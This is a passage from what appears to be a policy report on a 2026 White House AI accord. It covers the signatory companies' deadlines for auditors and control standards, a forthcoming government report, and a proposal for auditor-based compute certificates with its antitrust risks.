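The companies have since accepted some deadlines. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. OpenAI has presented its November assessments as part of its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. The government's next step is a report on AI's risks and opportunities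 from the new Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the report is due within 120 days, which is about 1 February if counted from the announcement on 4 October.

Developers could get a compute certificate through the auditors they hire. A, B and C could each write the same terms into their auditor's contract: the definition of a run, the monthly log, and a duty to send one of the three answers to the other two companies on the 15th. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could settle a common method of counting compute at those meetings. Agreeing on the limit there would expose them to the antitrust claims that the *Buist* plaintiffs are already making, unless the government had approved the agreement first.
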